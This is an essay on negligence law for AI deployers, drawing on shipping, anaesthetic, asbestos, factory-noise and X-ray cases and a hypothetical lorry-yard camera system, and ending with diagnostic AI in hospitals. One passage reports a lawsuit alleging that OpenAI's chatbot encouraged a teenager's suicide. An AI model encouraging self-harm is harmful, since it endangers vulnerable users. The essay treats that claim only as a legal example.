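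The brewing company accepted that its master had been negligent and that it was liable, but it wanted to limit how much it paid. The Merchant Shipping Act 1894 capped a shipowner's liability if the collision happened without the owner's "actual fault or privity", where privity means roughly knowing about the fault and going along with it. This test differed from ordinary negligence. The fault had to be the owner's own, so an employee's carelessness was not enough to remove the cap. The owner also had to prove that it was free of such fault, whereas in an ordinary negligence case the claimant has to prove fault. Britain has since adopted a treaty under which owners lose the cap only for intentional or knowingly reckless conduct, so the brewing company might well keep the cap today.

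In 1965 the brewer lost the cap on its liability. Its marine superintendent had paid too little attention to how the master navigated in fog and had not told the owner about the problem. The court applied an objective test, so not having thought of the danger was no excuse for managers. The owner should have made clear to the master how urgent it was to use radar properly in fog. The court also held that a company that runs ships as a sideline, as the brewer did, is in no better position than one whose main business is ships. Similarly, a haulage firm could not expect much sympathy if it argued that AI is not its main business.

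The tug owner was at fault for not providing a working device, and the brewing company for not managing the use of one it had. A deployer can breach the duty to manage a device's use by hurrying to provide the device. Suppose the haulage firm installs its gate system because its competitors have done so, and tells drivers to go when the light is green. Drivers who used to stop and look now pull straight out, much as the master entered a channel he would otherwise have avoided.

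Hand's reasons for requiring radios also limit any duty to adopt AI. A receiver gave a tug's master extra information, and he could still watch the sky and the barometer. An AI system that replaces a guard adds cameras but removes the guard's own observations. A firm that keeps the guard is hard to call careless until someone has measured whether the guard or the system does better at a gate like this one. The case for a duty would be stronger if the system only sounded an extra alarm when it detected a cyclist, provided that it was cheap and seldom missed one, and that drivers kept looking.

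### Who has to understand the device

An employer is generally liable for its employees' carelessness, so in an ordinary negligence case the court may not need to decide who in the organisation should have known what. That question matters more when the employee at the scene did nothing wrong. If the haulage firm told its driver that green meant the road was clear, and the driver reasonably believed it, the cyclist has to show that someone else at the firm should have known the system had trouble with rain. The shipping cases help because the limitation rules required judges to identify whose fault counted as the company's own.

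In *The Lady Gwendolen*, the head of the traffic department could count as the company without being a director. The court found actual fault in everyone who shared responsibility for the failure of management, from the board downwards. In a case reported in Lloyd's Maritime Law Newsletter, the shipping company Polsteam kept its cap on liability even though one of its captains and his staff were at fault. The judge, Staughton, found that top management had done what was reasonable for the owner of a hundred ships. Senior managers had understood the problems of using radar in fog, stressed them to the masters, and taken reasonable steps to see that ships navigated safely. They had to know how radar could mislead a crew and act on that knowledge, but they did not have to supervise every voyage.

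American law has a similar cap, which depends on the owner's "privity or knowledge". The Second Circuit's *In re City of New York* (2008) applied it to a Staten Island ferry that hit a concrete pier at full speed in October 2003, killing eleven passengers. The assistant captain at the controls was exhausted and had lost awareness of what was happening. A senior mate was also in the pilothouse, but he had no duties there and sat on a low bench from which he could not see where the ferry was going. A City rule generally required two pilots in the pilothouse, but Patrick Ryan, the director of ferry operations, had not properly distributed or enforced it, and he knew that some crews ignored it in good weather. Because Ryan ran that part of the City's work, his negligence counted as the City's, and the City lost the cap.

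The brewing company's superintendent failed to pass information up, and Ryan failed to make sure a rule reached the people below him. Either failure could happen at the haulage firm. An engineer may know that the cameras work poorly in the wet but not tell the manager who decides how drivers use the light. Or the manager may write "stop and look when it rains" in a document that no driver sees. The person who decides what the system is for needs to know its limits, and so does anyone who acts on its output, though the driver needs to know only when to distrust the light.

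### Standards for a young technology

The ferry case also shows that judges may look at what other operators do when the *Carroll Towing* formula gives no clear answer. The court was comparing a fairly small burden with a very small chance of a disaster, and it found the comparison inconclusive. The City pointed to ferries that sailed with one licensed officer in the pilothouse, but none was comparable in size or capacity. The injured passengers and families pointed to Washington State's ferries, which required two qualified people, but the court did not think one careful operator established a custom.

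The court found a better guide in a Coast Guard regulation that required a crew member, in addition to the pilot, to keep watch in or near the pilothouse. The regulation did not strictly apply, because it covered ships with paying passengers and the Staten Island ferry was free. The judges saw no connection between the fare and the appropriate precautions, so they adopted the regulation's content as the standard of care. They declined to adopt the City's own rule, because always requiring two pilots would demand more than reasonable care. A deployer's internal AI policy may likewise require more than the law does, though ignoring the policy can still be damaging evidence.

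Hurwitz and Lu surveyed reported cases about technology and found that complying with a standard almost never settles a negligence claim, and that failing to comply is rarely enough by itself to establish one. Courts consider what a party is using the standard to prove, whether the standard covers the defendant and the risk in question, and whether it reflects what people knew at the time. The sample was fairly small, but the finding fits the tug and ferry cases.

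Hurwitz and Lu describe AI as being in a "pre-standard" phase. The International Organization for Standardization and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology have already published frameworks for managing AI risks, but these draw on little experience of accidents. This makes them weaker evidence of care, because a custom deserves respect largely for what a trade has learned over time. If the haulage firm follows one of these frameworks, it can show that it had a process for thinking about risks, but it has hardly any evidence that its light works in the rain.

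When AI practice is unsettled, a claimant can point to more careful deployers to show that a precaution is practical and affordable. If some yards test their gate systems in wet weather, a firm that does not will have to explain why. Hand was ready to call such a firm slack, but the ferry court wanted further reasons before treating the most cautious operator's practice as the standard.

A firm's lax practice is harder to challenge when the whole industry shares it. The Second Circuit said courts "will not lightly presume an entire industry negligent", and a jury may hesitate to blame one firm for doing what every other firm did. But the claimant can still win by pointing to a missing precaution, such as the £20,000 rain trial, even if no haulage firm in the country has ever run one.

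### Whether custom penalises innovators

*Torts and Innovation* (Parchomovsky and Stein, 2008) argues that courts discourage people from improving on custom by relying on it too heavily. In its example, a doctor invents a new way to stabilise the heads of patients with back injuries. Her method permanently injures 2% of patients and the customary one injures 5%, so hers would spare thirty people in every thousand. But doctors who use the old method can cite custom as a defence, while those who use the new one may have to compensate all twenty of the patients it injures. Parchomovsky and Stein call this a tax on innovators and a subsidy for people who copy existing methods. They expect it to push inventors towards small improvements on conventional technology.

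Parchomovsky and Stein propose either ignoring custom and comparing costs and benefits directly, or giving worthwhile innovations the same legal status as custom. They accept that custom makes trials easier to decide and more predictable, but think these benefits are small compared with the value of innovation.

Their example comes from medicine, the field most favorable to their argument, because courts defer to professional custom far more there than elsewhere. In ordinary negligence, a defendant who departs from custom can still show that the new method was safer, and Jane has the figures to do so. The tug owner in *The T.J. Hooper* lost for lagging behind other operators, not for adopting something new before them. Fear of liability can even speed up adoption. Hurwitz and Lu recount that courts were accepting X-ray images as evidence by 1897, two years after the first medical demonstration,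 and that surgeons were soon advised to use X-rays in difficult cases partly for their own protection.

Henderson (2016), in *Tort vs. Technology*, adds that American negligence law already protects innovators. Outside the special rules for products, courts generally do not impose strict liability on new technology, and they judge people by what they could have known at the time. These protections matter most for the hard-to-foresee risks of radical inventions. Henderson concedes, however, that nobody can be sure how a jury will apply the negligence standard, and that this uncertainty makes the standard work somewhat like strict liability. Parchomovsky and Stein are therefore right that innovators bear an extra cost, because even if Jane wins at trial, a doctor using the old method might have avoided a trial altogether.

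The best protection for a deployer of an opaque system is evidence like Jane's. She needs to show that her method injures fewer patients, but not to explain why. The haulage firm could make the same defence if it had counted how often its guard and its gate system each sent a lorry out in front of a cyclist, in both wet and dry weather. If it never counted, it cannot use that defence, even if the system was safer than the guard.

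## Anaesthetic ampoules, asbestos and factory noise

The doctor in Parchomovsky and Stein's example had figures showing that her new method injured fewer patients than the old one. Two anaesthetists at a hospital in Chesterfield had no such figures when they changed how they stored a spinal anaesthetic in the 1940s. In *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954), the England and Wales Court of Appeal had to decide whether the anaesthetists should have known what could go wrong.

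On 13 October 1947, Dr Graham gave spinal injections to two men, Roe and Woolley, who had come in for minor operations. Both were left permanently paralysed from the waist down. The anaesthetic came in sealed glass ampoules whose outsides were not sterile, so a needle that brushed the glass could carry an infection into the spine. To prevent this, Graham's senior colleague, Dr Pooler, had begun soaking the ampoules in phenol, a disinfectant. After some thought, Graham did the same. He knew that phenol leaking into a cracked ampoule would be extremely dangerous, so he inspected every ampoule before using it. The trial judge found that phenol had seeped in through cracks too fine to see or feel.

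The Court of Appeal held that neither Graham nor the hospital had been negligent. Competent anaesthetists in 1947 did not know about invisible cracks, and most British doctors had no chance to learn of them until Professor Macintosh published a textbook in 1951. Lord Justice Denning warned against looking at the accident "with 1954 spectacles". He thought that if judges blamed doctors for everything that went wrong, doctors would think more about their own safety than about their patients.

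But Denning also said that a hospital that kept soaking its ampoules after 1951 would have been negligent. The warning he quoted from a textbook of that year mentioned alcohol and spirit, not phenol. He evidently expected hospitals to see that it applied to other disinfectants. A published warning that one camera system fails in heavy rain might similarly put a haulage firm on notice about another that works in much the same way.

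### A cheap precaution against an unknown danger

Some hospitals dyed the disinfectant dark, which would have made a leak obvious. Graham could have arranged this simply by asking a nurse. Under the *Carroll Towing* formula, the burden of the precaution was close to zero and the possible injury was severe, so the patients appear to have an easy case.

They lost because Graham had no reason to give the instruction. He believed any dangerous crack would be visible, and he was already looking for cracks. He had never heard of using dye for this, and the only British paper on soaking ampoules that anyone could find did not mention it. Lord Justice Somervell added that it would be wrong to infer negligence merely because some other hospitals used dye. The tug owner in *The T.J. Hooper* was in a weaker position, because everyone at sea knew about gales. A precaution can cost almost nothing and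 still not be required if a reasonable person would not have known of the danger.

This is the most debatable part of *Roe*. The anaesthetic's manufacturer itself used deep dye, and analytical chemists knew the technique, but the judges compared Graham only with other anaesthetists. According to Denning, the patients' lawyer complained about the missing dye and about careless handling of the ampoules. The lawyer does not seem to have argued that the doctors should have tested the new storage method before relying on it. Testing might not have helped much, since invisible cracks seem to have been very rare.

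### An explanation that may be wrong

Denning thought the patients were entitled to ask the hospital how they had come to be paralysed. Under the principle of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), an accident of a kind that seldom happens without carelessness is itself some evidence of carelessness. The hospital answered by calling leading specialists to explain what had happened. Once the judges accepted the explanation, they considered only whether, on those facts, anyone had been careless.

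The explanation was always doubtful. The expert witnesses disagreed about it, and experimenters found it very difficult to make an invisible crack except with heat. Denning remarked that nobody had reproduced the kind of crack supposed in this case. The theory also required two ampoules used on the same day to have such cracks while all the others were undamaged. Some anaesthetists have since suggested that acidic descaler left in the hospital's steriliser contaminated the syringes or needles. If they are right, the court should have considered whether someone had failed to rinse the steriliser, and the hospital might well have lost.

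A haulage firm that cannot explain why its light turned green may be tempted to offer a plausible guess, such as a raindrop on the lens. *Roe* gives courts a reason to be wary of such guesses, because the cause a court assumes determines which precautions it considers.

### What an employer has to read

Graham did not have to know about a risk that his profession had not recognised, but people cannot just wait to be told about dangers. The best-known English statement of the duty to keep up with new knowledge comes from *Stokes v GKN* (1968), about a worker who died of cancer after years of contact with oil. Mr Justice Swanwick said that an employer may follow a general practice that has long caused no mishap, unless common sense or newer knowledge shows it to be clearly bad. Where knowledge is developing, the employer must "keep reasonably abreast of it and not be too slow to apply it".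 An employer who knows more than average about a risk may have to take more than the average precautions. The UK Supreme Court quoted Swanwick's statement in full in *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group Limited* (2011).

*Thompson v Smiths Shiprepairers* (1984) concerned shipyard workers who had lost their hearing. Mr Justice Mustill pointed out that leaving workers unprotected from noise had always caused harm, yet for a long time nobody regarded it as clearly bad. Industries treat some risks as inescapable until attitudes or technology change. Mustill accepted that an employer can be negligent for not seeking out facts that aren't obvious, but said courts should be slow to blame one for "not ploughing a lone furrow".

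Solicitors Journal's *Factory fit*, citing *Thompson*, gives 1963 as the year from which employers without special knowledge are liable for noise of 90 decibels or more. The Ministry of Labour published a booklet called *Noise and the Worker* that year. People had known for over a century that loud noise causes deafness, but the date reflects when the government told ordinary employers that they should act on it.

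*Baker* was about noise below the official limit. Mrs Baker started work in a knitting factory in 1971, aged 15, and worked for 18 years in noise of about 85 decibels. A government Code of Practice of 1972 set a limit of 90 decibels over an eight-hour day. Every three decibels doubles the energy, so noise at the limit had about three times the energy of the noise she worked in. But the Code warned that keeping to the limit would not remove all risk. Mrs Baker suffered a slight hearing loss, which the trial judge, Inglis, valued at £5,000.

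By 1976, an employer could have used a new British Standard to estimate how many workers would be harmed by noise below the limit. The Court of Appeal thought the calculation required only modest mathematical skill. Inglis had found that none of the employers had asked who in their factories was at risk, or how badly. He held that they didn't have to, because they could rely on the official limit until the late 1980s. The Supreme Court restored his decision by three votes to two, as UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2011) records. Solicitors Journal notes that five of the nine judges who heard the case at its various stages would have found for Mrs Baker.

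Mrs Baker had also sued under the Factories Act 1961, which required employers to keep workplaces safe so far as was reasonably practicable. The Court of Appeal held that what is objectively safe cannot change with time. A majority of the UK Supreme Court rejected this and judged safety by the knowledge and standards of the period, so Denning's objection to hindsight also applied to the statute.

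An ordinary employer therefore has to read official guidance written for employers, but usually not the statistics behind it. Some of those statistics filled 149 pages of tables, and two engineers told Inglis they had never come across a business using them. Lord Dyson listed circumstances in which following a code might be no defence:

- Interested parties have lobbied to weaken it.
- Workers, employers and legislators have all been apathetic about the risk.
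- The code has fallen behind the science.

The last of these is a particular problem for AI, because guidance written two years ago may describe systems that hardly anyone still uses. The 1972 Code also rested on years of research into workers' hearing and gave employers a numerical limit. The general frameworks for managing AI risk set no such limit on, for example, how often a light at a lorry yard may wrongly turn green.

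### How quickly an employer must act

British employers learned from a 1987 consultation document that a European directive would require them to offer ear protectors at 85 decibels. Inglis allowed ordinary employers about two years to respond, until the beginning of 1990. The Court of Appeal would have allowed six to nine months. The Supreme Court preferred Inglis's period because employers could reasonably wait for the new regulations, which came into force on 1 January 1990.

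Two years would be far too long for many AI risks. An employer introducing ear protection had to survey its factories, buy equipment and persuade workers to wear it. A haulage firm that learns its gate system is unreliable in the rain can tell its drivers that same morning to stop and look. Replacing the cameras may take several months, but that does not justify letting drivers rely on the light in the meantime.

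### Knowing more than other employers

Two of the companies in *Baker* would have been liable from the beginning of 1985, five years before the others. One belonged to the textile group Courtaulds, whose legal department and medical officer had recommended hearing protectors for noise between 85 and 90 decibels in 1983. The other was the hosiery maker Pretty Polly. In December 1982, its work studies department circulated a table predicting that 1% of workers exposed to 85 decibels would suffer hearing damage after five years, and 10% after forty.

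Guy Warwick, a smaller company, had never surveyed its noise levels, and there was no evidence that anyone there had heard of the 1972 Code. The judges treated it as an average employer, so it could not be liable for noise below 90 decibels until 1990. Inglis admitted it was unattractive that companies with safety departments should be worse off than companies that "wallow in relative ignorance".

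Lord Mance thought it was also wrong in law. He agreed that an employer should owe more if its extra diligence uncovers new facts. But Courtaulds and Pretty Polly had relied on public information and had simply taken a stricter view of it than everyone else. Lord Dyson answered that they understood the danger well enough to conclude that they should act, which was enough to make them liable. Lord Mance's view did not win a majority, so the earlier date stood.

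Dyson's answer is persuasive from the point of view of an employee whose managers had the table, but it also gives future employers a reason not to draw one up. Dyson's answer is the English counterpart of the rule in *Cervelli* that the experienced truck driver had to use what he knew.

### Makers have to find out for themselves

American judges have demanded much more of manufacturers. The leading case is the Fifth Circuit's *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corporation* (1973), decided under Texas law. Clarence Borel installed industrial insulation from 1936 until 1969, when asbestosis, a lung disease caused by inhaling asbestos fibres, disabled him. He knew the dust was bad for him, but he and his workmates believed it dissolved in the lungs. He later developed mesothelioma, a cancer, and died before the trial. The jury held six manufacturers liable and put the damages at $79,436.24.

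Doctors had reported asbestosis in a textile worker in 1924 and in American insulation workers by 1934, but the manufacturers argued that nobody could have foreseen the danger to insulation workers until about 1968. They relied on a 1945 study of navy shipyards, in which researchers found only three cases and called the work relatively safe. But 95% of the men examined had done the job for less than ten years, and the disease usually takes ten to twenty-five years or longer to appear. In 1965, Selikoff and colleagues reported signs of asbestosis in almost half of the 1,522 insulation workers they studied, and in over 90% of those with more than forty years' experience. The shipyard researchers had examined most of the men too early to rule out the disease, and a trial of a gate system that ends before the autumn rain has a similar weakness.

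Judge Wisdom held that a manufacturer must have "the knowledge and skill of an expert". It must keep up with scientific discoveries and test its product in proportion to the danger. None of these manufacturers had tested how its products affected insulation workers, or checked whether the workers were breathing more dust than the limit industrial hygienists had recommended since 1947. Wisdom also rejected the argument that it was up to the insulation contractors to warn their workers.

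The verdict the Fifth Circuit upheld was in strict liability, and the jury had cleared two of the six manufacturers of negligence. However, the judges explained that strict liability and negligence have essentially the same standard when the complaint is a failure to warn. A manufacturer must warn of dangers that it could have discovered with reasonable care. The court's statements about expertise and testing are therefore useful in negligence cases too.

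A company that only uses a product lacks the maker's expertise and owes only part of this duty. The employers in *Baker* did not have to research human hearing, but under the 1972 Code they were supposed to measure the noise in their own factories, a simple test that only they could run. The same division of work makes sense for AI. The developer should investigate why its vision models fail in the rain, while the haulage firm should find out how often the light is wrong at its own gate.

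A deployer that uses the system for a task the developer never tried has to do more of the testing itself, and an AI laboratory that runs its own model has to do all of it.

### Unknown, knowable and published risks

In 1947, a competent anaesthetist would not have known about the risk of invisible cracks in ampoules. By the 1930s, manufacturers could at least have learned about asbestosis among insulation workers by reading the medical journals and testing their products. From 1963, employers had published information about the danger of very loud factories. An AI system's failure mode can also go from unknown to knowable to published, and it may reach these stages earlier for the developer than for the deployer.

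In August 2025, the estate of Adam Raine, a teenager who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that its chatbot had encouraged him. As Ramakrishnan recounts, the complaint also alleged that the company had squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week before releasing the model in May 2024. OpenAI responded in November 2025 that it had tested the model thoroughly, including for its effects on users' mental health, and that the model had passed.

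Suppose a school had offered its pupils a chatbot built on a similar model. In May 2024, the school could plausibly have said that it did not know a chatbot might encourage a suicidal child. The developer would have had more trouble saying so, because it could have tested for that. By the end of 2025, the school would have had good reason to make inquiries, even though the lawsuit contained only allegations. Menlove likewise had good reason to heed his neighbours, although they did not know for certain that his hay would catch fire.

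It is less clear how specific a deployer's knowledge must be. Graham knew that cracks were dangerous but not that some were invisible, and the court excused him. All deployers of AI know in general that these systems fail unexpectedly. If that knowledge made a failure foreseeable, no deployer could use the defence that succeeded in *Roe*. Denning said that every advance in technique carries risks and still found no negligence, so such general knowledge probably does not prove a breach by itself.

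But it does affect which precautions are reasonable. Graham had no reason to think his inspections could miss a dangerous crack. Anyone who uses AI today has been told many times that tests miss things, so they have less excuse for relying on a single check when a mistake could kill someone.

### When it pays not to know

Pretty Polly's table is a small example of a problem Wagner described in the chemical industry in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997). People who sue over a toxic product must produce scientific research showing that it can cause an illness like theirs. The manufacturer is best placed to do this research. If it does none, probably nobody else will, and the claim fails for lack of proof of causation. If it does the research and finds a hazard, it gives the claimant their best evidence. Wagner reports that more than 80% of the chemicals in commerce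 had no toxicity research at all.

Regulation seems to make a large difference to how much is known about a product's hazards. Wagner cites a National Research Council study that found enough information for at least a partial assessment of the health hazards of 92% of drugs and 94% of pesticides, but only about 10% of unregulated chemicals. Drug companies can be sued too, so the threat of liability is unlikely to explain the gap.

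Wagner distinguishes between uncertainty that science cannot resolve and uncertainty that exists only because nobody has done the work. To show with 95% confidence that a chemical causes cancer in fewer than one animal in a million, researchers would need about six million rodents, half of them as a comparison group. No one can blame a company for not running that study. But many chemicals had not been through even basic tests, and courts left claimants to deal with both kinds of uncertainty. Some hidden behaviours of AI systems may be beyond any test available today, but a deployer can test whether a camera works in the rain.

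Wagner's argument is strongest for diseases that appear years later and have many possible causes, and weaker for immediate injuries. The cyclist can easily show that a lorry hit her after the light turned green, so the haulage firm gains less from ignorance than a chemical company would. A firm whose AI tool makes thousands of medical or hiring decisions slightly worse would gain more, because hardly any individual could prove that the tool had changed the outcome in their case.

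Ramakrishnan thinks AI companies have the same incentive. A developer can use its test records to show that it was careful, as OpenAI did in its answer to the Raine lawsuit. But the records can also help a claimant prove causation, and they can show that the company knew about the danger, which may lead to punitive damages. American regulators push car and chemical makers to test and disclose, but AI developers face much less of this pressure. Punitive damages are a smaller risk in England, where courts seldom award them.

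Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability would not solve the problem, because claimants would still have to prove causation. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run it on their own computers, will have no logs to show whether a hacker used its model, so victims will find it harder to sue. That gives the developer a reason to choose the riskier kind of release under strict liability. Under negligence, the developer has to weigh this advantage against the chance that a jury will find the release itself careless.

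### Whether failing to test is enough to lose

The natural reply is that failing to test is itself a breach, so ignorance protects no one. *Borel* supports this for manufacturers, and the earlier calculation about the rain trial supports it for the haulage firm. But a firm that cares only about its own costs will also consider how likely it is to lose in court.

In that calculation, the trial costs £20,000 and has a 4% chance of exposing a fault, in which case the firm would pay £200,000 for a guard. Running the trial costs the firm £28,000 on average. If the trial misses the fault, the firm has taken reasonable care and owes nothing. If the firm skips the trial, the expected harm is £100,000, and the firm pays only the part that its victims recover. Skipping the trial is therefore cheaper if the firm expects to pay for less than 28% of the harm.

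A chemical company facing claims over a slow-growing cancer might well expect to pay less than that. The haulage firm probably should not, because people hit by lorries usually know whom to sue. But they must still prove that a trial would have prevented the accident, and because the firm didn't run one, they lack the most direct evidence.

Ramakrishnan replies that American courts often relax the rules on causation when a defendant was clearly careless. In failure-to-warn cases, for example, some courts presume that the injured person would have heeded a proper warning. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), Judge Calabresi went further and wrote that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident then happens, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it. Skipping the rain trial was careless because it made accidents in the rain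 more likely, and the cyclist was hit in the rain.

Claimants in AI cases also have an advantage that Roe and Woolley did not. After the accident, an expert can run the same version of the gate system on thousands of wet-weather recordings and count the errors, whereas nobody could recreate the crack in the ampoule. The test is possible only if the firm or the developer has kept that version.

These points make ignorance a poor strategy for many deployers, but they don't remove the incentive to stay ignorant. A claimant who finds a memo like Pretty Polly's still has a much easier case than one who must reconstruct what a missing test would have shown. Wagner's later article, *When a Corporation’s Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (2022), proposes changing liability rules so that companies must rigorously investigate the harms they have chosen not to know about. Ramakrishnan doubts that courts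 can fix the problem through liability alone, and wants government bodies or neutral experts to make sure that AI developers investigate their models' risks before anyone is hurt.

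## Diagnostic AI in hospitals

Suppose a hospital buys an AI tool that flags emergency head scans that seem to show bleeding in the brain. Doctors need the result quickly, because a stroke patient with a blocked artery may need a clot-dissolving drug that can kill a patient who is bleeding. Neither the hospital nor the radiologist who reads the scans can trace why the tool flags one scan and not another. But doctors have long relied on things they could not explain, and courts have had more than a century to consider when doing so is negligent.

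### Treatments with unknown mechanisms

Selbst points out that product liability law has already dealt with products that their makers do not completely understand, and that drugs are the usual example. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but the pharmacologist John Vane did not discover how it relieves pain until 1971. Surgeons began using ether as an anaesthetic in 1846, and scientists are still working out how general anaesthetics make people unconscious.

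Doctors accepted these treatments because they could observe the results. Ether's effect was clear without statistics, since patients who would have screamed lay still. Most treatments have less obvious effects, so doctors came to rely on comparing similar groups of patients. In 1948, Britain's Medical Research Council reported a trial that randomly assigned tuberculosis patients to receive either streptomycin, a new antibiotic, or bed rest alone. After six months, 4 of the 55 patients on the drug had died, compared with 14 of the 52 on bed rest alone. Nobody then knew how streptomycin attacked the bacteria. Since 1962, American law has required drug makers to prove with controlled studies that a drug works, but not to explain why.

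The streptomycin trial also showed that evidence of performance can go out of date. In many patients the bacteria became resistant, and the drug stopped helping.

An AI tool could earn trust in the same way as a drug, but its results carry over less easily from one hospital to another. Every dose of streptomycin contained the same molecule, whereas the images a scan-reading tool receives vary with the scanner's make and settings and the kind of patients the hospital treats. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of a tool that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, which the medical records company Epic had supplied to hundreds of hospitals. The tool missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis at the university's hospital.

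### X-ray burns

Courts dealt with a poorly understood diagnostic device, the X-ray machine, early in the twentieth century. In *Sweeney v. Erving* (1913), a U.S. Supreme Court case, a woman with a suspected broken rib went four times to Dr Erving, an X-ray specialist, who X-rayed her back several times at each visit. She developed a burn that never healed and left her unable to work. She said Erving's wife, who assisted him, had told her that they had made a thousand or more exposures without an accident.

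Erving's witnesses testified that the machine was good and the operator careful, and several doctors said that no amount of care could rule out an occasional burn. The jury found for Erving, and the Supreme Court upheld the verdict. The patient had argued that the burn itself required Erving to prove he had been careful. Justice Pitney answered that under *res ipsa loquitur* a jury may infer carelessness from an accident but does not have to, and the patient still has the burden of proof. He did not decide whether the principle applied to X-ray burns. The same principle later helped the patients in *Roe* to demand an explanation.

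The thousand safe exposures must have sounded like stronger evidence than they were. By the 3/n rule of thumb used for the gate system's trial signals, the true rate could still have been as high as about one burn per 330 exposures.

Attitudes had changed by the time the Tennessee Supreme Court decided *Lewis v. Casenburg* (1928). Mrs Lewis had received 161 X-ray treatments over six years, and the last one burned a seven-by-nine-inch patch of her abdomen almost through to the intestine. The defendant blamed "idiosyncrasy", an unusual sensitivity to X-rays, but the experts said that such sensitivity nearly always shows itself at the first or second treatment. Dr Hedge, a Chicago specialist, explained that operators had once set exposures by their own judgment but could now calculate the dose using newer formulas. A severe burn now meant that the operator had either got the dose wrong or ignored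 warning signs on the skin.

The Tennessee judges concluded that "under modern conditions" a third-degree burn was a sign of negligence, and they sent the case to a jury. They did not need to know how X-rays damage tissue. Operators had learned enough about how X-rays behave to predict how bad a burn a given dose would cause, so judges expected more of them. Hedge also warned that 160 harmless treatments were no guide to the next one, because the doses accumulate. Similarly, a scan-reading tool's good record is a poor guide to its performance once the hospital replaces its scanner.

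### What other doctors would have done

Judges give the profession's own practice much more weight in medical cases than in those about tugs and factories. The leading English case is *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957). John Bolam fractured his pelvis during electroconvulsive therapy, in which doctors pass a current through the brain to treat depression. His doctor had not given him a muscle relaxant or arranged for anyone to hold him down. According to MDDUS's *A responsible body of medical men*, one distinguished psychiatrist called the lack of restraint "foolhardy", while other experts thought the doctor had acted properly.

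In *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), Mr Justice McNair told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper, even if other doctors disagree. The jury found for the hospital. Psychiatrists did not know how electroconvulsive therapy relieved depression, and still do not fully know, but the dispute was only about how to give it safely and what to tell patients.

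*The Bolam Test Lives On* (1998) notes that the *Bolam* test draws on cases going back more than a hundred years and had attracted considerable criticism. One obvious worry is that it lets doctors set their own standard. The House of Lords limited the test in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997). According to the passage quoted in isurv's *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority*, a doctor can be liable despite expert support if the judge is not satisfied that the experts' opinion is "reasonable or responsible". The experts must have weighed the risks against the benefits and reached a defensible conclusion, though the Lords expected judges to reject their views only rarely. Gatehouse Chambers' *Invitation to treat* (2023) confirms that *Bolam* still governs diagnosis and treatment.

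American courts have traditionally treated professional custom as the standard for doctors, and patients usually need an expert to prove what the custom is, unless the mistake is obvious to anybody, as when a surgeon leaves a sponge inside a patient. Courts have occasionally rejected the custom itself. Eye doctors did not routinely test patients under 40 for glaucoma, because it affected only about one in 25,000 of them, but in *Helling v. Carey* (1974) the Supreme Court of Washington held that they should have, since the test was cheap and harmless. It quoted Learned Hand's remark in *The T.J. Hooper* that a whole calling may lag behind. Few other courts have followed *Helling*, but *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) describes a broader move in the United States and Germany away from custom and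 towards what a competent doctor would do in the circumstances.

Professional custom gives more legal protection to a doctor who follows established guidelines than to one who departs from them on a tool's advice. *It's still 100% on me* (2026) reports interviews with doctors about a tool that recommends drugs. One doctor, who had testified in a malpractice case, thought that departing from guidelines because of the tool would carry the same legal risk as doing so because of a colleague's opinion. That seems right. A colleague may have good reasons for unusual advice, but a doctor who acts on it needs to know enough to defend the decision.

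Hospitals may have little settled custom yet for choosing and checking AI tools. If most hospitals simply trusted the supplier's figures, an English judge applying *Bolitho* would ask whether they had considered that the tool might perform worse on their own patients. It is also unclear whether *Bolam* applies, because buying software is partly a management decision. Whether or not it applies, a hospital would have a weak defence if it could not explain why it thought the tool was safe.

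### Dividing the work between hospital and doctor

A radiologist sees one scan at a time and may see only a few bleeds a month, so even a tool that misses one bleed in ten could appear reliable to them for a long time. The hospital, however, can compare the tool's outputs with thousands of old scans and with what later happened to the patients.

American law gives hospitals duties of their own that fit this division. In *Thompson v. Nason Hospital* (1991), the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania held that a hospital must take reasonable care to maintain adequate equipment, choose competent doctors, oversee patients' care, and adopt and enforce adequate rules. These duties are important in the United States because many doctors are independent contractors, and a hospital is not automatically liable for a contractor's carelessness. They matter less in England, where NHS hospitals normally employ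 their doctors.

The hospital should therefore decide which scans the tool may read, test it on local patients, tell the radiologists what it tends to miss, and withdraw it if it gets worse. The radiologist must use it within those limits and keep exercising ordinary medical judgment. Selbst recalls reports that Watson, IBM's cancer-treatment system, had suggested giving a patient with severe bleeding a drug that could make the bleeding worse. A doctor should catch that error without knowing anything about how Watson works.

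Doctors also need to know how often the tool is wrong when it flags a scan and how often it is wrong when it doesn't. Imagine 1,000 head scans, 50 of which show a bleed. The tool flags 49 of the 50, but it also flags 48 of the 950 scans with no bleed. About half its flags are therefore false alarms, so a radiologist who looks carefully and disagrees with a flag may well be right. Only one of the 903 unflagged scans shows a bleed. A hospital could truthfully tell its radiologists that the tool is "95% accurate", but that figure alone would give them little help in deciding how far to trust a flag or the absence of one.

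### Errors that a doctor cannot see

Selbst doubts that doctors can exercise much judgment over many AI tools. When an AI system does something people can already do, they can see its errors, such as a car's camera system mistaking a bus for open road. Other systems are valuable because they find patterns that people cannot see. Schweikart (2021), in *Who Will Be Liable for Medical Malpractice in the Future*, gives the example of Deep Patient, which developers trained on the records of about 700,000 people. It became very good at predicting diseases, including liver cancer, from patterns that no expert had pointed out.

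Suppose such a system diagnoses a patient with a rare disease, and the doctor sees no sign of it. Selbst argues that the doctor has no reasoned basis for accepting or rejecting the diagnosis and must take it "almost as an article of faith". The doctor may later learn whether the diagnosis was right, but often only because the patient was harmed. If no amount of care in using the system would have exposed the error, the doctor has not breached the standard of care. A court that held the doctor liable anyway would be applying strict liability, even if it called it negligence.

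Selbst acknowledges that this differs from foreseeability in its usual legal sense. Everyone can foresee that a diagnostic tool will sometimes be wrong and that a wrong diagnosis may injure a patient, but the doctor cannot foresee which diagnosis will be wrong.

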